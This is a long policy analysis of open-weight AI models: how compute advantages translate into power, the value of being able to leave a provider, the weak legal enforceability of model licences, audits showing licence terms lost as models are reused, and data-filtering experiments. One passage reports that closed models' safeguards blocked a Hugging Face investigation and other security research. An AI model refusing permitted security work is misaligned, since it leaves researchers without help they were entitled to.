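If the ministry and the group both rent the model, publishing the weights may leave the gap between them unchanged. The firms can no longer cut either of them off. But the firms may also have been holding the ministry back, by capping its use or refusing to work for it at all. Publication removes that limit, which helps the ministry far more than the group.

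If only the developer has a model, publishing the weights narrows the gap between the developer and everyone else. It also creates a gap between the ministry and the group, neither of which had the model before. A group that mainly fears the developer is better off, but one that mainly fears the ministry may have been safer before publication.

However, a developer that keeps its weights private can still sell them, or access to them, to the ministry alone, as in the first row of the table. A rich ministry might also train its own model or buy a similar one elsewhere. The better its alternatives, the less the ministry gains from publication, and the more likely publication is to help mainly the group. Whether a release spreads power therefore depends on what the ministry would have used without it.

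### How much additional compute adds

The scaling laws on which Amodei relies mostly describe how a model's accuracy changes with the computing power used to train it. After publication everyone has the result of that training, so the ministry's advantage depends on how much it gains from using more compute for inference, which is a different quantity.

Even for training, the public evidence has become thinner. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that he had believed in the same general hypothesis about computing power since 2017. That hypothesis may well be correct, but it doesn't give a value for a.

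The exponent *a* varies with the task. It is close to 1 when a job consists of many separate pieces, such as reading letters, because a thousand times as many chips can read a thousand times as many letters. It is much lower for a single hard problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) let an open-weight model make repeated attempts at 300 real software faults. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. Repairs grew about 3.5-fold for 250 times the compute, which corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.23. At that rate, a thousandfold advantage in compute would give about a fivefold advantage in output.

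For that figure, a fault counts as fixed if any attempt passed the software's tests. When no test can identify the right answer, further attempts help less and a is even lower. The figure also can't hold indefinitely, because the share of faults fixed can't exceed 100%.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times the training compute, which gives a result of the same order. Halving the errors doubles the length of task a model can finish, so a is about 0.15, and a thousandfold advantage in compute lets a model finish tasks about three times as long. Their estimate concerns training, so it is only a rough guide to what a user gains from running a model for longer.

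On these numbers, Amodei's claim holds best for work that divides into many separate tasks. A ministry reading every citizen's messages has millions of such tasks, so it gets nearly the full benefit of its chips. A citizens' group looking for errors in the ministry's budget has only one document to check, and a thousand times the compute would improve its result only moderately. The ministry's advantage in chips therefore threatens the group's privacy more than its ability to criticise the ministry.

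### Thresholds

Some tasks eventually stop benefiting from more compute. Once a model has translated a letter correctly, running it a thousand more times adds nothing. Suppose a task's maximum useful output is ten times what the group achieves. With a = 0.5, the ministry reaches that ceiling with 100 times the group's compute, and its other 900 units are wasted on that task. On tasks where the group can also reach the ceiling, the two are equal.

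There are also minimum hardware requirements, which work against the group. A user whose hardware can't hold a model's weights gets no output from it, although the formula would still give a small amount. The owner of one gaming card, for example, can't run Kimi K3. As small models improve, the group can do more everyday tasks, but the hardest tasks may stay out of reach if developers keep releasing larger models.

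### Private improvements on a public base

The calculation also assumes that both sides keep using the same model, but each can improve its copy. A ministry could fine-tune the weights on tax files, intercepted messages or years of its own case records, none of which the group has. If this made its copy twice as good for its purposes, the ministry's advantage at a = 0.3 would rise from 8 times to 16.

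Volunteers can also improve public models, and together they may have more ideas than any ministry. But the ministry can download whatever they publish, and a permissive licence doesn't oblige it to publish anything in return. It can therefore combine everyone else's public improvements with its own private ones, while the volunteers can use only what is public.

The ministry's lead lasts only as long as its improvements remain valuable. A new public model may outperform last year's model even with the ministry's private improvements, and the ministry then has to repeat its work on the new model. Private data is a more durable advantage because the ministry can reuse it with each new model.

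### Being able to leave a provider

The strongest case for publishing weights may be that it gives people the option to leave a provider. Having that option puts them in a better position, even if the open alternative is somewhat worse.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 for all users worldwide. The same article says that Anthropic's sudden rule changes, including a mandatory policy of keeping Fable 5 usage data for 30 days, had already made developers wonder how safe it was to build on any single closed provider. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study how losing access to the best American models would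 harm the country.

Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in this way. A company with working copies of an open model could have moved its work to them on the same day, with some loss of quality. Uljan Sharka, the head of the Italian AI company Domyn, told Mint that companies don't want to depend on two or three AI firms for the technology they run on.

The ability to leave also helps customers who stay. Suppose a closed model is worth 100 to a customer and the best open alternative is worth 80 after subtracting the cost of running it. The provider can take at most 20 from that customer, through its price or unwelcome terms, before the customer does better by leaving. Without an alternative, it could take nearly 100. Open models can therefore still limit what providers take, even if they lag closed models by a few months. Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, accepted that open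 weights strengthen competition in some uses and give customers greater control.

A customer's threat to leave a provider works only if leaving is practical. The customer needs hardware or a choice of hosts, and software that doesn't depend on one provider's product. Signal/Noise advises businesses to switch their main workflow to a different model and time how long the change takes. A customer who relies on rented machines no longer depends on the developer but still depends on the owners of chips, and is secure only while several of them compete. An open model usually has more hosts than a closed model has sellers, because any firm with enough hardware can host it.

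This argument applies to customers who want to leave a provider, but not to people who are subject to a deployer's use of AI. A citizen can stop paying a chatbot company but can't opt out of dealing with the tax office or the police. A government ministry is also a customer, and open weights let it leave a provider that refuses to help with surveillance, just as they let a citizens' group leave one that refuses to help with a protest. The ministry can make more use of this freedom because it has more hardware.

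Artzi adds that a variety of models may keep people from sliding into a single way of thinking, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone leaving. This supports LeCun's comparison with the press, since a country's newspapers can disagree usefully even when one has far more money than another. But the models have to actually differ, and a thousand lightly altered copies of one base model may share most of its assumptions.

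### Defence and attack

A thousandfold advantage in compute matters less if defending takes much less compute than attacking. Suppose a ministry has this advantage over each of 10,000 citizens' groups and divides its compute equally to break into all their computers. Each group then faces an attack using one-tenth of the compute it has for defence. If the ministry concentrates on one group, that group faces the full thousandfold advantage. Giving every group a capable model could therefore make mass intrusion take a lot of compute while doing little to protect the few people the ministry most wants to reach.

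This example assumes that one unit of attack takes about as many resources as one unit of defence, and the real ratio may be very different. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all the serious ones. But a defender can examine its own systems from the inside, and a flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the repair.

Defenders can also lack permission to use a model. In July, closed models' safeguards blocked an investigation by Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that security researchers had already complained of similar problems with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The programmer who writes as antirez calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab, when its staff test a new model or misjudge its power. If he is right, people outside the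 labs will need models that the labs can't withhold.

Amodei doubts that wider access generally favours defenders, and biology is his main example. Writing for Anthropic in July, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing and distributing Covid-19 vaccines. Much of a vaccine's delay comes from trials, manufacturing and delivery, so neither a ministry nor a citizens' group could close the gap just by running a model on more chips.

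## What the law lets a developer forbid

Most people who download an open-weight model never sign anything or deal with its developer. To forbid them a use, the developer needs a legal right that binds strangers, usually copyright. Copyright law forbids copying a protected work without permission, and downloading a file copies it. A licence grants that permission on conditions. Anyone who breaks a condition loses the permission and infringes the copyright, even if they never read the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software licence as enforceable on this basis.

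AI developers borrowed the arrangement from software, and it may not work for AI models. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) examined the legal claims a model developer could bring in the United States and found serious weaknesses in nearly all of them.

### Copyright in the weights

Under American copyright law, only a human can be an author. The U.S. Copyright Office explained in 2023 that a person must have had creative control over the work. It compared prompting an AI system to giving an artist instructions, because the user says what they want but the system determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley think much the same is true of training, since the developer chooses the data and the method but an automatic procedure sets each of the billions of weights.

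Copyright also excludes anything purely functional, such as a procedure or a method of operation. A computer uses weights to turn an input into an output, and nobody reads them for what they express. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, calls a weights file "basically data".

A developer could compare weights to compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a string of numbers that people don't read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, so the compiled numbers still carry that person's expression, whereas nobody wrote the weights in this sense.

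A developer could also base a copyright claim on the training data. Copyright can protect an original selection of material even when other people own the individual items, so the developer might claim the weights as a compilation. But most developers scrape whatever they can from the web and filter it automatically, which leaves little room for creative selection, and the weights rarely resemble the collection. A developer could also make the model memorise text that the developer owns, then argue that every copy of the model contains a copy of that text. Few developers would risk this, because authors and publishers are making the same argument about their own works in lawsuits against AI companies.

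Copyright probably does protect the program that runs the weights, since people wrote it. A downloader can simply run them with a different program.

No court has settled whether model weights qualify for copyright. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) want licences to restrict more uses, but they also consider copyright in weights unlikely.

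### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found that copyright protects a model's weights, the developer might not be able to use copyright to enforce a ban on military use. Breaking a license term is infringement only if the term is a condition, meaning that it limits the permission to copy. A promise about something else is a covenant, and breaking it is at most a breach of contract.

One question in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) was whether World of Warcraft players infringed copyright by using programs that played the game for them, which the game's terms forbade. The court held that these players broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or any other right that copyright gives its owner.

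A ban on military use fits copyright poorly because an army makes the same copy whether it downloads a model to translate documents or to choose targets. A requirement to include a copyright notice when passing on the model fits better because it concerns distribution. Developers may therefore find it easier to enforce terms that protect their credit for a model than terms that protect other people from it.

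### Contract

A contract can restrict the use of something that nobody owns, but it binds only those who agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepts by ticking a box, but are much more reluctant when the terms are behind a link that the user had no reason to notice. According to Henderson and Lemley, the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, require users to click to accept the terms. But people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing.

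If a researcher accepts the terms, downloads the weights and posts them on another site without attaching a licence, a ministry that downloads them from there has made no promise to the developer. The developer could sue the researcher if the terms required the researcher to pass the terms on, but winning wouldn't take the model away from the ministry.

Copyright law can also defeat a contract claim against someone who did agree. Congress decided what copyright covers, and under a doctrine called pre-emption, state law can't recreate a copyright that Congress withheld. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

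- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright and can therefore stand. Many courts follow it.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The site didn't own the lyrics and was trying to control copying by contract.
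- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge threw out claims over the copying of public social media posts. He warned that terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people would create a private copyright system.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the least enforceable, because they come closest to acting as a substitute for copyright and may also violate competition law. Bans on harmful uses, especially narrow ones, are more likely to be enforceable. A clause against impersonating real people, for example, concerns privacy more than copying. A developer who wants to prevent surveillance therefore has a stronger legal argument than one who wants to keep out rivals, if the surveillance agency accepted the terms.

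Other laws add little. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the federal anti-hacking statute doesn't cover people who merely misuse something they were allowed to access. The rules against breaking digital locks don't help a developer that published its model without one, and trade-secret law doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

### Remedies and the missing lawsuits

A court can order a copyright infringer to stop, but the usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation. A developer that gave its model away will struggle to prove a loss, because it loses no sale when an army uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

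When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Almost all licences for open image generators forbid making intimate pictures of real people without their consent. When website owners used the generators to make such pictures anyway, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the developers, sued them.

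Cost can't fully explain this, since some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. They also have a reason to avoid setting a precedent. Many trained their models on material scraped from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and a court that enforced an AI company's terms might later enforce a website's terms against that company.

The position seems not to have changed since. AI Productivity describes a legal notice that Meta sent over its Llama licence, but this was a warning rather than a lawsuit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* found that, as of March 2026, nobody had sued over Cursor's use of Kimi without attribution.

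Licences do lead to lawsuits when the parties know each other. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes Fastcase's claim that Alexi, a company that licensed its database of court decisions, broke their agreement by training a commercial AI product on the data. Alexi has denied any breach. Fastcase knew who had its data and what Alexi had agreed to do with it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy.

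### Law outside the United States

Scholars have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. The EU also has a database right, which protects investment instead of creativity and has no American equivalent. It covers collections whose items a user can retrieve one by one, and model weights hardly fit that description, because a single weight is meaningless without the billions of others. The US Copyright Act wouldn't pre-empt a contract claim under German or French law, but the developer would still need a defendant who had agreed to the terms.

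Recent German litigation concerns claims against developers. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) takes its title question from a Munich court's July 2026 preliminary ruling in a case involving GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, and the AI music company Suno. If weights can contain copies of songs, songwriters gain a claim over the model, but its developer gains no new right against the people who use it.

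### What three kinds of licence forbid

Developers release their models under very different terms. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and attached an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. OpenRAIL is a family of similar licences that other developers can adopt. The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were originally written for software.

| | Llama | OpenRAIL | MIT and Apache 2.0 |
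|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Violence, harassment, military use and others | Harassment, harmful falsehoods, medical advice and others | None |
| Limits on who may use it | Companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta | None | None |
| Duties when passing it on | Include the licence; since Llama 3.1, begin a derived model's name with "Llama" | Impose the same forbidden uses on the next user | Keep the licence and copyright notices |

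Llama's licence makes a rare attempt to prevent capture by restricting companies based on how many users they have. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The clause covers a handful of Meta's largest rivals. It doesn't cover companies that pass the threshold later, or armies and interior ministries, which have no monthly users in this sense, however many chips they own. Because the clause restricts competitors, it may also be more vulnerable in court than the list of forbidden uses.

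Llama 2's policy forbids collecting sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". This clause would prohibit a company from using the model to spy on its customers illegally, but a state that has legalised its own surveillance could use the model for it without breaking the clause.

OpenRAIL licences can go further by forbidding uses that local law allows. The version released with the first Stable Diffusion model forbids using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but it has no general ban on military use. It tries to bind third parties by requiring anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the next user. This works if everyone in the chain complies, or if the weights have a copyright that binds people who never agreed to the licence.

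Some developers have chosen a permissive licence and tried to add restrictions separately. Alibaba released most of its popular Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and published a separate usage policy that neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with the licence, which already grants everyone broad and unconditional rights. In January 2026 they found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, and only 21.2% included a use policy in their documentation or licence terms. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) found several developers offering permissive and restricted models in the same family on the same date.

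### The dilemma for freedom-minded developers

Under the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for software, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. This rules out bans on military use, as does the Initiative's standard for AI. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, classed the Llama 3.1 licence as nonfree in January 2025.

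The rule makes it practical for programmers to build software from hundreds of other people's components. If each author could exclude users they disapproved of, programmers would have to check every author's list before combining components, and only people whom no author had excluded could legally use the result. The rule also protects unpopular users, such as a clinic or a dissident group whose work some authors oppose.

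A developer who publishes weights to free people from gatekeepers must therefore either let armies use the model or become a gatekeeper. If it bans armies, it gives up the open-source label and loses some users, because some projects and company lawyers accept only standard open-source licences. It is much less certain that the ban would stop armies. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, the developer can't enforce the ban, and the restricted model may in practice be almost as open as an unrestricted one.

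A copyleft licence lets anyone, including an army, use a work, but whoever distributes a modified version must share it on the same terms. This is compatible with open-source principles, and it responds to the complaint that powerful users take public improvements and return nothing. But an army that fine-tunes a model and keeps the result to itself doesn't distribute anything, so it doesn't have to share its changes. Copyleft also depends on copyright, so if copyright doesn't cover the weights, copyleft fails along with the other conditions.

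### When the user is a state

Suppose copyright protects the weights, the ban on military use is a valid condition, and the developer has proof that an army broke it.

An American developer suing a foreign army first has to overcome sovereign immunity. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 keeps most claims against foreign states out of American courts. It makes an exception for commercial activity connected with the United States, but planning military operations would hardly count as commercial. The act also shields military property from seizure, so even a developer that won might collect nothing. The developer could instead sue the individual researchers or institutes in their own country, but the courts there belong to the same state as the army. Meta therefore had little legal recourse against the Chinese military researchers who allegedly used Llama.

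If the army is American, the developer can sue for money but can't make it stop using the model. When the United States infringes a copyright, section 1498(b) of Title 28 of the US Code allows the owner only a claim for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The same applies when a contractor infringes while working for the government with its authorisation or consent, so the developer can't get round the rule by suing the company that installed the model. U.S. Congress (1960) introduced this arrangement for copyright.

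The payment might be small. The owner can claim "reasonable and entire compensation", including the minimum of $750 a work that copyright law sets for cases where losses are hard to prove. A developer that charges nobody for its model would struggle to justify much more. The text on GovInfo also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so the developer could not use the section to claim payment if American forces copied and ran its model at a base overseas. If the weights have no copyright, the developer cannot claim under the section at all.

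A contract claim goes to the same court, because the US Code (GPO, 2011) gives the Court of Federal Claims jurisdiction over claims based on a contract with the United States. The remedy is generally money here too. The developer would also have to show that someone with authority to bind the government had accepted the terms, and a soldier who ticked a box on a download page probably lacked that authority.

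### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures forbid harmful uses directly. A statute binds everyone in its jurisdiction, including people who downloaded a copy of the model without agreeing to any terms, and public authorities can enforce it. Legislators also have to debate a statute in public, whereas a company writes its terms alone and may be more willing to enforce them against competitors than against people who harm others.

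Henderson and Lemley are wary of statutes that rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act makes large providers put hidden marks in AI-generated content and require their licensees to keep the marking function. A provider that learns that a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce such a licence term. The act itself also orders a licensee to stop using the system after revocation, and that order has more force than a private licence term. But someone who took the weights from an unofficial copy could still deny being a licensee.

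Their proposal works better for crimes by individuals and companies than for the conduct of states. A parliament can forbid its police to use AI for mass surveillance, but it can also authorise the surveillance or exempt the army. Private terms were appealing partly because they didn't depend on the state's agreement. They can also cover conduct that a government is not allowed to ban. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech prevents legislators from outlawing much hate speech, but a private licence can prohibit it.

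Defenders of responsible-use licences can reply that a term may change people's behaviour without reaching a court. Henderson and Lemley concede much of this. They cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel obliged to keep contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them, and they accept that a company may obey a doubtful clause to avoid an expensive lawsuit it would probably win. Company lawyers do take such clauses seriously. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complains in TechTarget that custom licences create a legal risk that genuine open-source licences don't. That risk can also deter companies from breaking the terms.

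Chae and colleagues want to strengthen the effect with standard use policies, open-weight model licences that incorporate those policies, and better documentation for each model. Users would then find it harder to claim they didn't know the rules, and lawyers would have fewer unfamiliar texts to worry about. This is the most practical case for restrictions. The measures could plausibly keep a cautious company from selling a surveillance product built on a model whose licence forbids it.

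The same caution can stop useful work. Llama 3.2's policy forbids removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers who want to test them. A careful university may drop such research because of the ban, while a criminal removes the measures anyway. Legal terms deter those with something to lose in court, and a ministry or an army has far less to lose there than a company or a university.

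## What audits of model repositories show about compliance

A cautious company can obey a licence's ban on surveillance only if it knows about it. Researchers can measure how often a licence's terms stay with a model when it is reused, because many models, and programs built on them, are public. Several teams have collected licence records from Hugging Face, and some have compared them with records from GitHub, where programmers share code.

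### How many models carry restrictions

Behavioural-use clauses now cover more models than in early 2024, but a smaller share of licensed models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found OpenRAIL and similar licences on 41,700 model repositories in January 2024, or 24.0% of those with any licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 79,000. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found AI-specific licences, a category that includes Llama's, on 19.0% of licensed models in April 2025. The two 2025 figures probably differ because the teams counted different licences.

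Restrictions are about as common among the 500 most-downloaded models. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% had a use policy, made up of 17.8% with custom licences that contain the restrictions and 3.4% from Google's Gemma family, which has a separate policy. Another 19.2% were Qwen models, whose usage policy they did not count.

Some developers have dropped behavioural-use clauses. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. Developers who keep restrictions don't necessarily prohibit military use. McDuff and colleagues offered a free online tool that builds a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones, and people created 308 licences with it in 14 months. They often chose clauses on disinformation, but chose clauses on warfare, injury or death less often. McDuff and colleagues suspect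 that users thought a text generator was unlikely to cause such harms. The share of models with behavioural-use clauses therefore overstates how many developers have tried to stop armies from using their models.

### From model to application

The largest audit of what happens next is *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. It covered 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and about 140,000 GitHub projects. To connect models with applications, Jewitt and colleagues took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and proceeded as follows:

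1. They searched GitHub for Python files that contained a model's full name, such as "bigcode/starcoder".
2. They analysed the structure of each file and kept it only if working code loaded the model, since a name can also appear in a comment. They recognised such code from about 11,000 known patterns.
3. They read the model's licence from its Hugging Face page and ran a licence scanner over the project's files.
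4. They checked the two licences against a table of which licences are compatible.

The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, forbids certain uses. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up with a similar method, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a licence they could classify. The AI-specific licence had disappeared in 314 of them, so a person who read only the application's licence would not learn that the model had any forbidden uses.

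The 2025 audit compared licences on 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 128,568 of them, or 35.5%, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because a permissive licence had replaced a more restrictive one. Models with AI-specific licences accounted for most of these conflicts, and only 0.4% of the applications using such models kept a licence of that type. The overall conflict rate was not higher mainly because most links began with a permissively licensed model, which had few terms for an application to drop. *Don't Trust the Label* found that AI-specific licences were kept more often, at a rate of 4.2%, but it included only models that declare their training data.

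The number of these conflicts that are breaches depends on a legal assumption. Jewitt and colleagues read AI-specific licences as requiring every application that uses the model to include the licence's terms. The conflict rate was 35.5% on this reading, 3.2% with the European Commission's compatibility table, and 1.1% with a table from an earlier academic study. The researchers argue, reasonably, that tables designed for ordinary software miss restrictions on use. But a program that loads a model by name normally downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the GitHub project may contain no copy of the model, and its MIT licence may cover only the author's own code.

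A preliminary finding from the audit supports this more innocent reading. Of the projects that used closed models through a company's programming interface, 81.5% also had permissive licences. Their developers can hardly have meant to relicense a model they never possessed. Programmers seem to choose a familiar licence for their own work without thinking about the model. The audit is therefore good evidence that users can rarely learn about a model's restrictions from an application's licence, but much weaker evidence that a third of the links are unlawful.

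Copyleft terms carry over more often at this step, in 25.3% of cases in the 2025 audit and 39.0% in the follow-up. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for checking copyleft for decades, whereas ordinary licence checkers have no precedent for handling restrictions on use. Some of these cases may be coincidental, because a programmer can choose a copyleft licence for unrelated reasons.

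### From model to model

Fine-tuned models are a clearer test of compliance, because anyone who publishes a complete one is distributing an altered copy of the original weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to build family trees linking each model to its parent, the model it was adapted from. They compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them.

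The licence changes mostly ran in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. The Gemma and Llama licences and some OpenRAIL licences came near the start, while most of those near the end were permissive or copyleft. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement. Yet when a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions.

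Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued. The direction of the licence changes fits this, but 85% of the fine-tuned models kept their parent model's licence, so fine-tuned models are much more likely than applications to keep the original licence label.

In a larger audit, *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked 908,449 models with a known parent or child and found that 13.2% had lost restrictive terms that applied to an ancestor. When developers fine-tuned a model, they replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one in 8.05% of cases. The rate was about half that when they only compressed the model to save memory. Han and colleagues suspect that people who spend their own money and data on fine-tuning come to believe the result is entirely theirs.

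More often, the licence label goes missing. An adapter is a small file that changes a model's behaviour without replacing all its weights. Only 4.49% of the models that people adapted in this way lacked a licence, but 56.67% of the resulting adapters did. Automation may explain part of this. Laufer and colleagues found wording that indicates automatic generation in the documentation of about 30% of derived models, and a derived model's documentation was on average half as long as that of the model it came from. A developer who lets software write the model's page may never think about the licence. Missing labels matter most for OpenRAIL licences, which depend on each person in the chain to pass the terms on.

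### Missing licence texts

Even permissive licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require anyone who passes on a work to keep the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested whether those documents were present in the first place. They traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, then examined those in which the dataset, model and application were all under one of these three licences.

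| Permissively licensed item | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Compliance failures start with the original publishers. Developers on Hugging Face usually state the licence as a label in the model's documentation, whereas GitHub users usually add a separate licence file. Large organisations are no better at this than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documentation and a separate licence file.

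The audit looked for licence files by name instead of scanning everything, so it will have missed some. In a trial on 1,089 repositories, searching by name found at least some of the licences in 93.6% of the cases where a full scan found any. That error is too small to explain why more than 95% of models had no licence text.

When a model did have both documents, only 121 of 2,104 links from such models to applications (5.75%) preserved the notice. Again, some of these applications may not have contained the model itself. But including a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model, so leaving it out suggests habit more than defiance. The low rate is also a bad sign for developers who hope at least to receive credit for their work.

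### What public repositories can't reveal

These audits cover published models and programs on GitHub, so they miss a ministry that fine-tunes a model and runs it on its own servers. They also miss a company that sells a service based on a model but keeps its version private. The audits therefore measure carelessness among people who share their work, many of them small developers, much better than they measure capture by powerful actors.

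The audits also cover only part of what is public. Jewitt and colleagues started with 1,922,385 models, but uploaders had declared the training data for only 7.1% of them, and those uploaders may be more or less careful than average. The searches for applications covered Python files and favoured popular models. All the audits depend on licence labels that uploaders choose and may get wrong.

A missing clause also doesn't prove that anyone has used the model for a forbidden purpose. A student who builds a homework helper with StarCoder and releases it under MIT has probably harmed nobody. Intact licence files don't prove compliance either, since an army could keep them all in place while using the model to choose targets.

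Evidence of misuse requires a different method. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked at what uploaders advertised and found 23,947 image models offered for uses that the hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About 12% of these models remained available elsewhere after a ban. This method is unlikely to detect misuse by a government ministry, which has no need to advertise.

### Tools for tracking adherence

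Existing software can often discover that a public project uses a particular model, but not what the project uses it for. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". They suggest public channels for reporting breaches, and two technical aids:

- A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour by which a developer can recognise its own model.
- A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output.

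The researchers argue for fingerprints and watermarks but did not test them against real breaches. An investigator has to examine or question the model to check for a fingerprint, and needs its output to find a watermark. A ministry that analyses intercepted messages has reason to keep both the model and its output secret.

The tools researchers have tried out check labels and documents. Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a prototype that compares licences and recommends alternatives. It could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. This shows that suitable licences exist, but not that programmers would adopt them or obey their terms.

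Han and colleagues demonstrated their system, an interactive map of how models descend from one another, on a Llama derivative. The model's page listed three parents, but the map showed 19 ancestors, including one whose licence forbade commercial use. That would help a company lawyer who wants to comply. Han and colleagues describe the system's warnings as indications of risk, not legal judgements. The system follows only the relationships that developers declare, so it would not detect a model that someone had trained on Llama's output without saying so.

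Another approach is to attach to each model a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components, licences and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an existing generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator filled in every field that the format requires, but the fields on limitations and responsible use were often empty or lacked detail, because it can only collect what developers have written, and many have written little about how others should use their models.

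Chae and colleagues propose requiring people to acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it, and letting repositories remove models linked to repeated misuse. They suggest comparing misuse rates between well-documented and poorly documented models to test whether these measures work, but expect cause and effect to be hard to establish. *Don't Trust the Label* advises developers who need compliance to use contracts or gated access, which makes people request a model before they can download it. Gated access could give the developer a list of people who downloaded the official copy, but not of people who later got the model from them.

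## Experiments on building limits into the weights

Some researchers are trying to build limits into a model's weights, because every copy keeps what the developer trained into them, while a licence can get lost in copying. A developer can leave certain knowledge out of the training data, or train the model so that later fine-tuning towards a forbidden skill fails. The developer can also put a hidden mark in the model and look for it in other people's products.

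### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, and further training can bring it out again. If a developer removes a subject from the training data, the model never learns it.

The leading experiment comes from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They proceeded as follows:

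1. They had an AI model extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. They searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few to need a second look.
3. In the strictest version, they discarded all the rest. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier over the documents flagged for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones.
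4. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained, and one on the unfiltered data for comparison.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

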